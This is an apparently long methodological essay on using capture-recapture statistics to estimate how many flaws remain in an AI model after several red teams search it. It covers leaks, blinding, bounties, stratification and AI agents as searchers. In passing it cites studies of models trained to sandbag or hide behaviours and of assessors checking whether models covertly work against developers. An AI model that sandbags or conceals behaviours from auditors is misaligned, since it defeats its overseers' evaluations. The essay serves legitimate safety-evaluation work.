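In the running example, team A found 40 flaws and team B found 30, with 12 in common. Suppose six of the flaws that only team A found leak to team B, which confirms that they work and reports them. Team B now has 36 flaws, the overlap is 18, and Chapman's estimate falls from about 97 to about 79. The teams have still found only 58 distinct flaws between them, so the estimated number left to find drops from 39 to 21. The standard error also shrinks, from about 16.5 to about 9, because a larger overlap normally means a more precise estimate. The rough 95% interval now runs from about 61 to 97, so if the target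 has 100 flaws, the leak has made the estimate less accurate but made it look more precise.

The three counts alone give no hint of this, so the organiser has to prevent leaks, or at least record them.

### How results leak

Most leaks are innocent, and some come from the organiser's own efforts to be helpful.

| Channel | What another team can learn | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chat or help desk | Prompts, or questions that give away an idea | A separate channel for each team; general answers go to everyone in the same words |
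| Leaderboard | Which harms or tools others have broken | No scores until the blind search ends |
| Duplicate notices | That someone else has already reported this flaw | The same automatic receipt for every finding |
| Common coordinator | Hints from someone who has read the other team's reports | A coordinator who cannot open the findings |
| Visible patches | Where a weakness was until yesterday | A frozen copy; a ban on testing the live product |
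| Earlier reports | Flaws in this target or its predecessor | The same documents for every team; separate analysis of flaws already known |
| Staff who change teams | Everything they saw in their old team | No moves before the blind search ends; disclosure of past work on the target |

Duplicate notices reveal other teams' results, but this is easy to overlook because they look like ordinary courtesy. A team that hears "we already have this one" three times in a morning will reasonably search elsewhere, which makes the overlap smaller than it would have been without the notices. A slow reply or a missing payment can reveal the same information.

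A coordinator can also steer a team without meaning to. Someone who has just read team A's report on poisoned files may ask team B whether it has tried uploading anything. The coordinator has to announce start times and deal with outages, but can do both without seeing the findings. *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals* (Schlossberg, Chase and Griffin, 2016) describes an unusually strict version of this separation. Two observers on the same side of an aircraft counted elephants separately, with an opaque cloth between them and intercoms that kept each from hearing the other. One recorder signalled to the other by hand when a stretch of the survey began or ended. The researchers matched the sightings afterwards, mostly from photographs.

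Organisers should test these barriers in a trial run before relying on them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team tried to work out which ones did. The researchers first ran an easier trial game, partly to look for gaps in the barriers between the teams. A referee enforced the rules, and members of the searching team had to disclose any forbidden information they believed they had seen. The final game had two phases that used the same models, so the searching team did not learn its results from the first phase before starting the second. An overlap exercise can copy these measures with little effort. Disclosure should carry no penalty, because a team that would lose its fee for admitting a leak will probably keep quiet.

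### Repairing a leak afterwards

Epidemiologists often face this problem when they use the overlap between official registers to estimate how many people have a disease or use a drug, because one register may pass its cases on to another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and compare the practice to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again in the second catch.

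In a simulation of 200,000 people and three registers, two of the registers referred some of their cases to the third. An analysis that treated the registers as independent estimated the total at 154,400, with a 95% interval that was only 1,400 people wide and far from the true total.

More elaborate statistics did not reliably help. Four models with different assumptions about the links between registers all fitted the simulated data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 141,000 to 198,900. The highest was nearly right, but only someone who knew how the referrals worked could have picked it. With real data on problem drug users in England, the same four models gave estimates from 288,000 to 927,000. Jones and colleagues therefore advise choosing sources without complicated links or, if that isn't possible, recording where each case came from and when.

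Sometimes the link is a person who contributes to both lists. *Legionnaires' disease* compares two Belgian lists of cases, and the microbiologists who contributed to one were also legally required to report cases to the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* raises a similar suspicion about hospital doctors, who code the diagnoses in one database and often report cases to the others. A contractor who works for two red teams would create the same kind of link, and separate chat channels for the teams would not remove it.

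Each finding should therefore carry a time stamp and a line on where the idea came from. An organiser can often use these to correct for a leak. Suppose team B saw a list of ten of team A's 40 flaws, three of which it would have found anyway. If team B then reports 37 flaws, 19 of them shared with team A, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 40 × 37 / 19, or about 78. Deleting all ten from team B's list also removes the three genuine matches, which raises the estimate to 40 × 27 / 9 = 120.

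A better method is to treat the ten like flaws patched halfway through the exercise, removing them from both lists and then adding them back to the estimate, which again gives 100. This works if team B would have been about as likely to find the leaked flaws on its own as the other flaws team A found, and if the organiser knows which flaws leaked. A rumour that "tool use is wide open" is much harder to correct for because it doesn't identify particular flaws.

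### What blinding cannot remove

Blinding keeps teams from learning each other's findings during the exercise, but it doesn't affect what they already knew. They may have read the same papers and collected the same jailbreaks. Participants in Gray Swan's competition, for example, reused strategies they had seen on other models. Teams have even more in common if they use the same AI model to generate attacks.

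In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into language models and had an AI agent try to identify them in many separate runs. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If a target had 50 flaws as easy to find as the first and 50 as hard as the second, two such runs would each find about 60 flaws and share about 47. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total would then be about 76 instead of 100, even with perfect blinding.

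An organiser can partly correct for this by setting aside flaws that were public before the exercise. Suppose five of the 12 shared flaws appear in a published report that both teams had read. Without them, the teams have 35 and 25 flaws, 7 of them shared, and Chapman's estimate is 116. Adding the five back gives a total of 121, compared with 97 when all 12 are counted as shared finds. The organiser should list the known flaws before the search starts, because anyone who does it afterwards may be tempted to label embarrassing matches "already known".

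Each team can declare in advance which attack collections, tools and AI models it plans to use. These declarations help a reader judge whether a large overlap reflects a well-searched target or two teams with similar methods, although they don't make the teams independent. If two declarations look nearly identical, the organiser can replace one of the teams before the exercise starts.

### Searching blind first, then together

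Keeping the teams separate for the whole exercise wastes the chance for them to learn from each other. A trick that one team half understands may be what another needs. The organiser can keep most of the benefit of sharing by dividing the exercise into a blind stage and a joint stage.

During the blind stage, teams send their findings to a sealed electronic box that stamps the time and returns a standard receipt. Nobody matches or validates findings at this stage. Each finding needs the full conversation, the settings and the source of the idea, because the team can't add to it later. A team that doesn't trust the box can also give every other party a cryptographic hash of its report, a short string computed from the file. The hash can later be used to prove that the file hasn't changed, and it reveals nothing about the contents.

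At the deadline, the organiser stops accepting findings and copies the lists for the matchers. The teams see each other's findings and start working together only after this. Anything they find from then on is useful to the developer but does not count towards the estimate, even if a team says it was about to find the flaw anyway.

Eick's software inspectors worked in this order, reading alone before they met. *Practical Bias Correction in Aerial Surveys of Large Mammals* (Lubow and Ransom, 2016) describes the same order in counts of wild horses from aircraft in the American West. Observers in the front and back seats sat on either side of a partition and kept radio silence until they had passed a group of horses. Then they could talk, agree on the size of the group and circle back for another look. The estimate of the chance of detection used only what each observer had spotted alone.

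Other researchers had identified every horse in three of the areas, so Lubow and Ransom could check their estimates. Across six surveys, these ranged from 8.5% too low to 13.7% too high. Their model also allowed for group size, terrain and other things that affected how easy the horses were to see, so keeping the observers separate doesn't fully explain the accuracy. In a fourth area, they surveyed before and after managers removed 467 horses, and estimated a drop of 509. They attributed the error to the helicopter, which had disturbed the animals. Observers who never speak to each other can still get a wrong estimate if searching changes what they are searching for, as it does when teams test an AI agent that remembers earlier attacks.

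The joint stage reduces the number of unfound flaws without changing the estimated total. If the teams find 15 more flaws together, they know of 73, and about 24 of the estimated 97 remain. This is approximate because teams that pool their skills may find flaws that neither could have found alone, which the original estimate left out. The joint stage is also a crude check on that estimate. If it turns up 50 new flaws, the total is at least 108, so the blind stage's estimate of 97 was too low. Finding few new flaws is much weaker evidence that the estimate was right, because the teams may be tired or stuck.

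### What the blind stage costs

Teams learn from each other later because of the blind stage, and it is uncertain how much that matters. The loss seems to have been small in software inspection, where Lawrence Votta, one of Eick's co-authors, later found that meetings turned up few defects that nobody had already found alone. Red teams probably lose more, because a working attack can often be adapted to other harms, whereas finding one mistake in a document rarely helps anyone find the next.

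Sharing results early can also narrow the search, because every team may turn to the first attack that works. The automated red team ASPIRE found far fewer vulnerabilities when it kept reusing successful attacks than when it kept exploring. That comparison involved one system rather than several teams of people, but it suggests that more sharing may not always uncover more flaws.

Teams that search blind also duplicate some work, which takes time they could have spent finding other flaws. Wildlife researchers have a method that avoids this. In *The importance of evaluating standard monitoring methods*, a study that counted piles of moose droppings, one observer pointed out each pile aloud while a second recorded it and looked for any that the first had missed. The two regularly swapped roles. The researchers chose this method because it is more precise and quicker in the field than two independent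 searches, and it doesn't require matching the two observers' records afterwards.

A red-team version would give team A's list to team B and ask only for new flaws. Swapping roles is essential because the teams may not be equally good. Suppose team A finds 40 of 100 flaws and team B adds 18. An analyst who assumes that the teams are equally good would estimate the total as 40² / (40 − 18), or about 73. Now suppose the organiser splits the search space into halves with 50 flaws each, and each team goes first in one of them. In the first half, team A finds 20 flaws and team B adds 9. In the second, team B finds 15 and team A adds 14. From these four numbers, the analyst can work out that team A finds 40% of flaws and team B 30%, which puts the total at 100.

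The developer could even repair the first team's flaws before the second team starts, provided the repairs don't also close flaws that nobody has found yet. However, reading the first team's successful attacks may well make the second team better at finding new ones, whereas hearing about one pile of droppings doesn't make an observer better at spotting the next. If so, the second team finds more flaws than it otherwise would, which distorts the estimate by an unknown amount. The blind stage is therefore safer when the estimate matters, and the sequential method suits exercises where time is short or matching findings is impractical.

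Keeping findings sealed also delays fixes. If the teams search blind for two weeks and then work together for one, the developer may not hear of an ordinary flaw for two weeks. That delay is tolerable for an unreleased model, but for a live product the organiser needs a way to tell the developer about flaws before the blind search ends.

### Reporting severe flaws at once

The organiser can appoint a disclosure officer, who has no other role in the exercise, to handle urgent findings. Written criteria define what counts as urgent, typically a flaw in a live product that an attacker could use today to cause serious harm. A team that finds such a flaw files it in the sealed box as usual and sends a copy to the officer, who confirms it and contacts a named person at the developer. No one tells the other teams that an urgent report exists.

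The developer then repairs only the live product. The ban on testing that product matters here because a team that notices a new refusal can infer roughly what another team reported. Public release notes can reveal the same information, so the developer should keep them vague until the blind stage ends. The few employees who handle the repair should have no contact with the teams.

Sometimes the developer also has to change the frozen copy, for example because attackers could reach it too. The developer should not delay this repair to protect the estimate. The organiser can record the time of the repair and later apply the correction for patched flaws. If both teams report the same urgent flaw to an officer, both reports count towards the overlap, since neither team knew of the other's.

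### Paying for duplicates

Many bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report security flaws, reward only the first person to report each flaw. A company that just wants to fix its product has no reason to pay twice. But an organiser estimating overlap needs duplicate reports, and this rule discourages them.

Suppose team B finds its usual 30 flaws but suspects that team A has already reported the more obvious ones, so it leaves out six of the 12 that both teams found. Its list shrinks to 24 and the overlap to six, and Chapman's estimate rises from 97 to about 145. If the organiser keeps only the first report of each flaw and team A always reports first, team B is left with 18 flaws and no overlap, and the estimate rises to 778.

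The simplest remedy is to pay the same amount for every valid flaw on each team's blind-stage list, whether or not another team also found it. At $500 each, the top bounty at Generative Red Team 2, the example's 70 findings would cost $35,000, compared with $29,000 for the 58 distinct flaws. The extra $6,000 pays for the 12 matches, which the estimate depends on.

Paying for duplicates gives teams a reason to swap lists secretly, since both can then collect for the same flaw. Time-stamped logs make this riskier, because a team that discovers a flaw by itself usually leaves some failed attempts in its log. A flat fee removes the incentive to swap. OpenAI promises in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment to outside assessors depend on their results. But a flat fee gives a team little financial reason to keep searching once the easy flaws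 run out, so the contract should specify the hours of search.

Research groups also care about who gets credit for a discovery, and wanting to publish first can have the same effect as a first-finder bounty. The organiser can promise in advance to credit every team that had a flaw on its sealed list.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models with access to some internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for Apollo to study whether models could covertly work against their developers, for Goodfire to analyse the insides of models during training, and for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded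 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The groups are not conducting an overlap exercise, and their tasks differ so much that a small overlap between their findings would be almost no evidence of how much they had all missed. Still, the terms of their agreements are a useful guide to what the organiser of such an exercise would have to negotiate.

Keeping the teams from sharing results directly may be easier than keeping the developer from passing them on. The sample contract that OpenAI published in 2025 treats an assessor's work as confidential and bars the assessor from disclosing it to others, which already forbids one team from briefing another. The clause does not bind OpenAI, which can read the reports and is the common coordinator for all four groups. To blind the teams, the developer would have to promise that employees who have seen one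 team's findings won't advise another.

Limits on access can help keep the teams unaware of each other's results, even if they are unwelcome for other reasons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may talk freely only with pre-approved employees, and quotes the researcher Sydney Von Arx complaining that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots, and losing that help is a real drawback. But employees would also use Slack to discuss what the other assessors had just found. As a compromise, an organiser could let each team interview employees who haven't seen the other teams' work, and open the internal messages once the blind stage is over.

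Publication is harder to reconcile with blinding. Transluce's six-week project starts in early December, so it should finish around mid-January. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project, announced in mid-November, which would run until at least mid-March. Goodfire intends to publish findings as it goes. If these groups were searching for the same flaws, those that finished early could reveal their results to the rest by publishing.

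OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, but a delay doesn't necessarily protect the blinding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before they become public. If the developer uses that time to patch the system while other teams are still attacking it, those teams won't see the report, but they will be testing a changed system. An overlap exercise would need a frozen copy of the system and a common embargo that lasts until the last team has sealed its findings. On this timetable, Transluce would have to hold back its report for about two months. Assessors who value their independence may reasonably refuse an embargo that the developer can extend, so the contract should fix the end date and let only someone other than the developer extend it.

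## Assigning methods and areas of search to teams

Two blinded teams can still have the same strengths and so miss the same flaws. The organiser can reduce this problem by assigning each team's methods and search areas, and can correct for part of what remains.

### When both teams find the same flaws easy

The Lincoln–Petersen formula works as if each team had one detection probability for all flaws, but the probability varies from flaw to flaw. Let p₁ be the chance that team A finds a particular flaw and p₂ the chance that team B does. For blind teams, the chance that both find it is p₁ · p₂, so the expected overlap is N times the average of p₁ · p₂ over all N flaws.

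The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. This gives:

Expected overlap = N · (mean p₁ · mean p₂ + covariance)

The Lincoln–Petersen formula leaves the covariance out. On average, its estimate is therefore roughly:

Estimate ≈ N · (mean p₁ · mean p₂) / (mean p₁ · mean p₂ + covariance)

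Suppose two teams test a target that has 50 flaws in chat and 50 in tool use. Each team finds 60% of the flaws in the area it is better at and 20% in the other, so it finds 40 in total. The table compares the case where both teams are better at chat with the case where team A is better at chat and team B at tool use. Sums list chat first, then tool use.

| Strengths | Team A | Team B | Shared | Distinct flaws | Pooled estimate | Separate estimates |
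|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 30 + 10 | 30 + 10 | 18 + 2 | 60 | 80 | 50 + 50 |
| Opposite | 30 + 10 | 10 + 30 | 6 + 6 | 68 | 133 | 50 + 50 |

The covariance is +0.04 for the similar teams and −0.04 for the opposite ones. The opposite teams find eight more flaws, yet the pooled estimate makes their search look far less complete. It puts the number of remaining flaws at 65 for the opposite teams, when 32 remain, and at 20 for the similar teams, when 40 remain.

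Estimating each stratum separately gives 100 in both cases, because in this example all flaws within a stratum are equally easy for a given team to find. The organiser should define the strata before the search, for the same reason as the matching rule.

A few broad strata are usually better than many narrow ones, because narrow strata have fewer matches and a difference of one match can then change the estimate greatly. The similar teams had only two matching findings in tool use, which gives an estimate of 50 for that stratum. With one match the estimate would be 100, and with three it would be 33.

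Strata also can't correct for differences in detection probability within a stratum. If both teams had a 0.9 chance of finding each flaw in one half of the 50 chat flaws and a 0.3 chance for each flaw in the other half, each team would still find 30 on average. But they would share 22.5 on average, so the estimate for chat would be 40 instead of 50. To reduce this error, the organiser needs teams that find different flaws easy even within the same stratum.

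### Lessons from software diversity

Engineers who build safety-critical software have studied a similar problem in N-version programming, where several groups write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. N-version programming works best if the programs fail independently, just as capture–recapture works best if teams miss flaws independently.

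In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project and answered questions by email, so that no one could pick up hints in conversation. They ran every version on a million random test cases. More than one version failed on 1,255 of these, while their test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases.

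About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and every common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Working in isolation didn't prevent them from making the same mistakes, though Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from a single application and may not extend to others.

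Eckhardt and Lee had already explained how this can happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They defined an input's difficulty as the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen versions fail together is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. For two red teams of the same kind, the covariance is also a variance, which can't be negative, so on average their overlap makes the estimate too low.

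*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to groups that use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can in theory be zero or negative. If it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied the theory to searching for faults, which is much closer to red-teaming. It used an experiment in which computer science students searched two railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Some students read the code and others tested how the program behaved. After exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained.

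The table shows the average estimate that the Lincoln–Petersen formula would give for each pair of searchers, calculated from the published miss rates for each fault. Estimates are percentages of the true total, and beside each is the share of faults that both searchers would miss.

| Pair | Estimate, program 1 | Estimate, program 2 | Missed, program 1 | Missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 84% | 84% | 23.5% | 25.3% |
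| Two testers | 83% | 75% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker, one tester | 99% | 115% | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair missed the fewest faults in both programs. Its estimate was nearly right for program 1 but too high for program 2, where checkers tended to find what testers missed. Pairs that used the same method gave estimates 16% to 25% too low.

The faults fell into two classes, depending on whether the code dealt with the routes of trains over sections of track. Testers were better at finding the four route faults, and checkers were better at finding the other twelve. Within each class, the covariance between checkers and testers was almost zero, which surprised Littlewood and colleagues. If all 16 faults are treated as one set, the estimate from a checker and a tester is 6% too high, and estimating the classes separately brings it to within 1% of the true value. For two checkers, separate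 estimates only raise the result from 84% to 88% of the true value, because some faults within each class were hard for all checkers.

The experiment suggests that using different methods and estimating by stratum work better together than either does alone. But it involved only sixteen planted faults and a few dozen students, which makes it weak evidence about red-teaming, and an organiser can't count on finding such convenient strata.

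### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest assignment gives every team the same brief, but the teams will probably spend most of their time on the same easy targets. Giving each team its own area, such as chat for one and tool use for another, avoids duplicate work but leaves no overlap between findings. A third option is to have every team search all the areas, with each team using its own methods.

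To compare them, suppose that each hour of searching finds a constant fraction of the flaws remaining in a stratum. A specialist team that finds 60% of the flaws in its own area with half of its time misses 40%. With all of its time, it would miss 0.4², or 16%, and find 84%. The table uses the same 100 flaws as before and gives both teams the same total time. The last column is a rough standard error for the sum of the two separate estimates. It is the square root of the summed stratum variances, each of which is about N(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (p₁p₂) for a large sample.

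| Assignment | Distinct flaws | Shared flaws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same brief, both teams better at chat | 60 | 20 | 29 |
| Separate territories for two specialists | 84 | 0 | No estimate |
| Two specialists, half their time in each area | 68 | 12 | 16 |
| Two specialists, three quarters of their time in their own area | 77 | 8 | 17 |

Teams with separate territories find the most flaws by a wide margin. If the developer only wants a list of things to repair, this arrangement is the best of the four. But nobody could tell from the results whether 16 flaws remain or 160, and if the only team working on tool use misses a kind of flaw there, no other team will find it.

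If each specialist team spends a quarter of its time in the other's area, the teams find seven fewer flaws in total, but an estimate becomes possible. With an equal split, they find nine fewer again, and the precision barely improves. These numbers depend on the assumed detection rates, but some uneven split is probably worthwhile whenever teams have clear specialities. The contract should state a minimum number of hours for each stratum, because a team free to choose will drift back to the area it knows. After the blind stage, the specialists can return to their own areas and look for some of the flaws missed because of the split.

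The same-brief assignment has the largest overlap but the least precise separate estimates. Of its 20 matches, 18 are in chat, so the estimate for tool use is based on only two.

The teams' methods should make different kinds of flaws easy to find. One team might hold long conversations with the model by hand, another might run automated searches, and a third might read the code of the agent's tools and work out an attack from it. Two teams that both write jailbreaks by hand differ much less, even if their members come from different countries.

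Littlewood and colleagues also show that if several methods are equally effective, spreading the searches over them as evenly as possible works best. With five searches and three methods, for example, a 2-2-1 split should leave fewer faults undetected than a 3-1-1 split. An even spread can be the wrong choice if one method is much better than the others, because repeating a strong method may find more than using a weak one for the first time.

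### What randomising can fix

If every team starts with chat and finishes with tool use, all of them reach tool use tired or short of time. Suppose each area has 50 flaws, 100 in total, and each team finds 50% of the flaws in the area it searches first and 30% in the other. Two teams that follow the same order share 17 flaws on average, and the pooled estimate of the total is 94. If they follow opposite orders, they share 15 and the estimate is 107.

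Randomising each team's search order removes this error on average over many exercises, but in a single exercise with two areas it still produces one of the two errors. Randomising works better if the organiser splits the search into, say, 20 short sessions and shuffles them separately for each team, because the chance effects of order then tend to cancel out. With only two or three long sessions, separate estimates for each stratum work better.

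Organisers can also assign methods to teams by drawing lots, provided that every team is competent in all the methods. If teams choose their own, the most skilled team may pick the most promising method, and nobody will know whether its results came from the team's skill or the method. Drawing lots makes no sense for specialists, who are valuable because they can use a method that others can't.

Individual tasks can also be assigned at random. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out in *STAR* that red teamers with an open brief tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. They had 225 people attack a language model, using a program that filled in an instruction template with random values for each attempt. Instructions could specify the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate and a demographic group to target, while the red teamer chose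 the topic. For attacks aimed at a demographic group, half of the attackers belonged to that group and half did not, so the researchers could separate the effect of the attacker's identity from that of the target.

These attacks were less clustered on a topic map of the conversations than those from two earlier exercises. The most common themes were still gender stereotypes, racial bias and medical questions, which reflected the instructions. Randomly assigned tasks spread effort across the organiser's list of harms but never lead anyone to a harm outside it.

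Random tasks also do not make hard flaws easy to find. Two teams that know the same tricks will succeed on the same tasks, even if both get random instructions. Random instructions stop a skilled team from following up a promising lead, so an organiser might use them for only part of the blind stage and let the teams work freely within each stratum for the rest.

### AI agents as teams

An organiser can restart an AI agent hundreds of times for much less than the price of another human team. The runs are perfectly blinded because none has access to the others' results, but two runs of the same agent are also the clearest case of two teams for which the same flaws are easy to find. They therefore overlap more than they would if their findings were statistically independent, and the excess is exactly the variance that Eckhardt and Lee described.

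Restarts are more useful when the organiser pools them into one team. In the earlier example with 50 easy flaws (detection probability 0.6) and 50 hard ones (0.1), two single runs used as two teams give an estimate of 66. If the organiser instead pools five runs of the agent and compares them with a human team that has the same probabilities as a single run, the agent finds 99% of the easy flaws and 41% of the hard ones, and the estimate rises to 77. With 20 runs, the agent finds nearly all of the easy flaws and 88% of the hard ones, and the estimate rises to 96. Repetition brings the agent closer to being equally likely to find every flaw, which the estimate requires of one of the two teams. It doesn't help with flaws that the agent never finds, and it produces extra findings that someone has to validate and match.

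Using different models should make agents less alike, and the security company SRLabs has some evidence of this. Nohl's *Beyond Fable* describes a 2026 comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6 reviewed the code of a financial dashboard and a voting application. Together, the models flagged 53 categories of vulnerability, only two of which were common to all four.

Several things besides diversity could have produced this result. SRLabs didn't validate the categories, and false alarms tend to appear on only one list. Gemma4 reviewed only the dashboard, so no category specific to the voting application could appear on all four lists. The models also worked from different prompts. Claude got a general instruction and GLM-5 a structured one, while the two small models each got six narrow tasks written by another Claude model.

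The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around a model, can change what an agent finds even if the model stays the same. When SRLabs split one long prompt for the dashboard into several shorter ones, Claude's raw count of findings rose from 22 to 43 and GLM-5's from 28 to 54. In another test, Qwen did all the searching while a different model planned the review. With plans from Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen reported critical flaws that it never reported with plans from Claude Fable 5, such as a way to stuff the ballot without logging in, but it missed some known bugs that it had found with Fable's plans.

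Maintainers of open-source software report the opposite pattern. Lang (2026) wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on the oss-security mailing list, that Red Hat was receiving reports of the same issue from several independent groups that use language models, while the issue was still secret. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complaining of "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

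The duplicate findings probably didn't come from a model that was trained on one researcher's bug and then revealed it to another. In iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, the developer Greg Dahlman points out that these bugs stay secret for at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a new model. Similar searches with similar tools are enough to explain the duplicates.

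These reports give no counts, and they don't contradict the SRLabs result. A maintainer sees reports from everyone who searches a popular program. If 200 people search it and each has a 1% chance of finding a certain bug, the chance that at least two of them find it is about 60%. The chance that two particular people both find it is only 1 in 10,000. A maintainer can therefore receive many duplicates even if any two searchers overlap very little. An organiser needs to know the overlap between specific pairs of searchers and the number of flaws each searcher found.

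An organiser could measure how much a shared model or scaffold affects the overlap between two agents' findings by combining two models with two scaffolds and running each combination twice, for eight runs in total. Suppose that, after validation, pairs of runs with the same model and scaffold give an average estimate of 60 flaws. Pairs that share only the model give 75, pairs that share only the scaffold give 80, and pairs that share neither give 95. Runs with shared parts probably missed the same flaws, so the estimate of 95 deserves the most weight. It could still be too low, because all the models may have learned from the same public jailbreaks. It could also be too high if the two models have opposite strengths, so the organiser should make the same comparison within each stratum.

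### Grading how independent the teams are

A developer that hires two red teams will usually describe them as independent, but readers can't easily judge what that means. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose replacing the word with three grades, each from 0 to 3, for who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the auditor won't disclose its components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

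The proposal concerns an auditor and the system it audits, but its reasoning about shared components also applies to pairs of red teams. In the underlying model, each shared component sometimes makes both reviewers miss a fault for the same reason, and otherwise they miss faults independently. The authors use a standard formula to convert the resulting correlation ρ into a number of effectively independent reviewers:

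Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored AI outputs rather than searching for flaws, so the figure may not transfer, but it can illustrate how correlation affects an estimate of the total number of flaws. Suppose that two teams each find 90 of 100 flaws and their misses have this correlation. Together they would find 95.1 flaws on average, and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total would be about 95.4. That estimate is less than 5% too low, but it would imply that the teams had missed only about 0.3 flaws, when they had actually missed about five.

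The model sets the correlation between reviewers to zero when they share no components, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge is an assumption. The railway experiment casts doubt on it. The code checkers were people who worked separately, with no AI model in common, yet the published miss rates imply a correlation of about 0.25 between two checkers' misses. Some of this may come from their shared training, which a list of software components would also leave out.

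The model also restricts the correlation to values between 0 and 1, but in the second railway program the correlation between a checker's misses and a tester's was about −0.15. Negative dependence helps an auditor because fewer faults go undetected, although it makes the estimate from an overlap exercise too high. An organiser who read a high grade as proof of zero dependence would overlook this error.

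The authors assumed the numbers attached to the grades rather than measuring them. For instance, they assume that 90% of an AI auditor's misses are common-cause when the auditor and its target belong to the same model family. They calculate that a typical internal audit with such an auditor would catch and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect, but this ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% under other plausible values.

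Taking the lowest grade also discards information. In the paper's calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch anywhere from 0% to 51.6% of faults in the worst case. An internal team with very different technology and tamper-proof records gets a 1 because of who controls it, yet it does better than an audit with 2 on every scale, which catches 45.8%. A single grade is even less useful for an overlap exercise, because who pays a team and which AI model it uses affect the estimate in different ways. The organiser should instead publish a list of the models, scaffolds, attack collections and staff that each pair of teams shared. The rule about undisclosed components should still apply, so if a team won't say which model it uses, readers should assume that the other team uses the same one.

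Results from two teams cannot show how much the shared components matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare their model with one in which reviewers share no components but some faults are harder to find than others. They set both models so that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and any two reviewers both miss 4.9%. The models' predictions differ once there is a third reviewer. In the shared-component model, three reviewers together miss 4.65% of faults and nine miss 4.64%, while in the difficulty model three miss 3.20% and nine miss 0.94%. An organiser with only two teams therefore could not tell whether hiring more teams of the same kind would uncover most of the remaining flaws or almost none of them.

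## Recording effort and logging every attempt

When team A finds a flaw that team B doesn't, team B may have tried to trigger it and failed, or may never have looked in that part of the target. A list of successes doesn't show which happened, and the difference can greatly change the estimate.

In the running example, team B missed 28 of team A's 40 flaws. Suppose 8 of the 28 were in chat, where both teams searched, and 20 were in tool use, where team B sent no prompts. In chat, then, team A found 20 flaws and team B found 30, with 12 in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 20 × 30 / 12 = 50. If team A found 40% of the flaws in tool use, as it apparently did in chat, tool use has 50 flaws and the pooled estimate of 100 is right. If tool use was harder and team A found only 10%, there are 200 flaws there and 250 in the whole target.

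The counts are 40, 30 and 12 in both cases. An organiser with a log of every attempt would know to report an estimate of 50 for chat and no estimate for tool use.

People who test AI agents have a similar problem when they record only passes and failures. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that a credible test needs a record of the agent's inputs, each step it took, its outputs and how the grader reached a verdict. A red-team log needs much the same information, plus a record of effort.

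### What to log

| Field | What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Team and operator | A code for each person or AI agent | Effort and findings per searcher |
| Time | Start and end of each attempt, from one clock | Order of discovery; signs of leaks |
| Stratum | The part of the search space, from the organiser's list | Effort per stratum; separate estimates |
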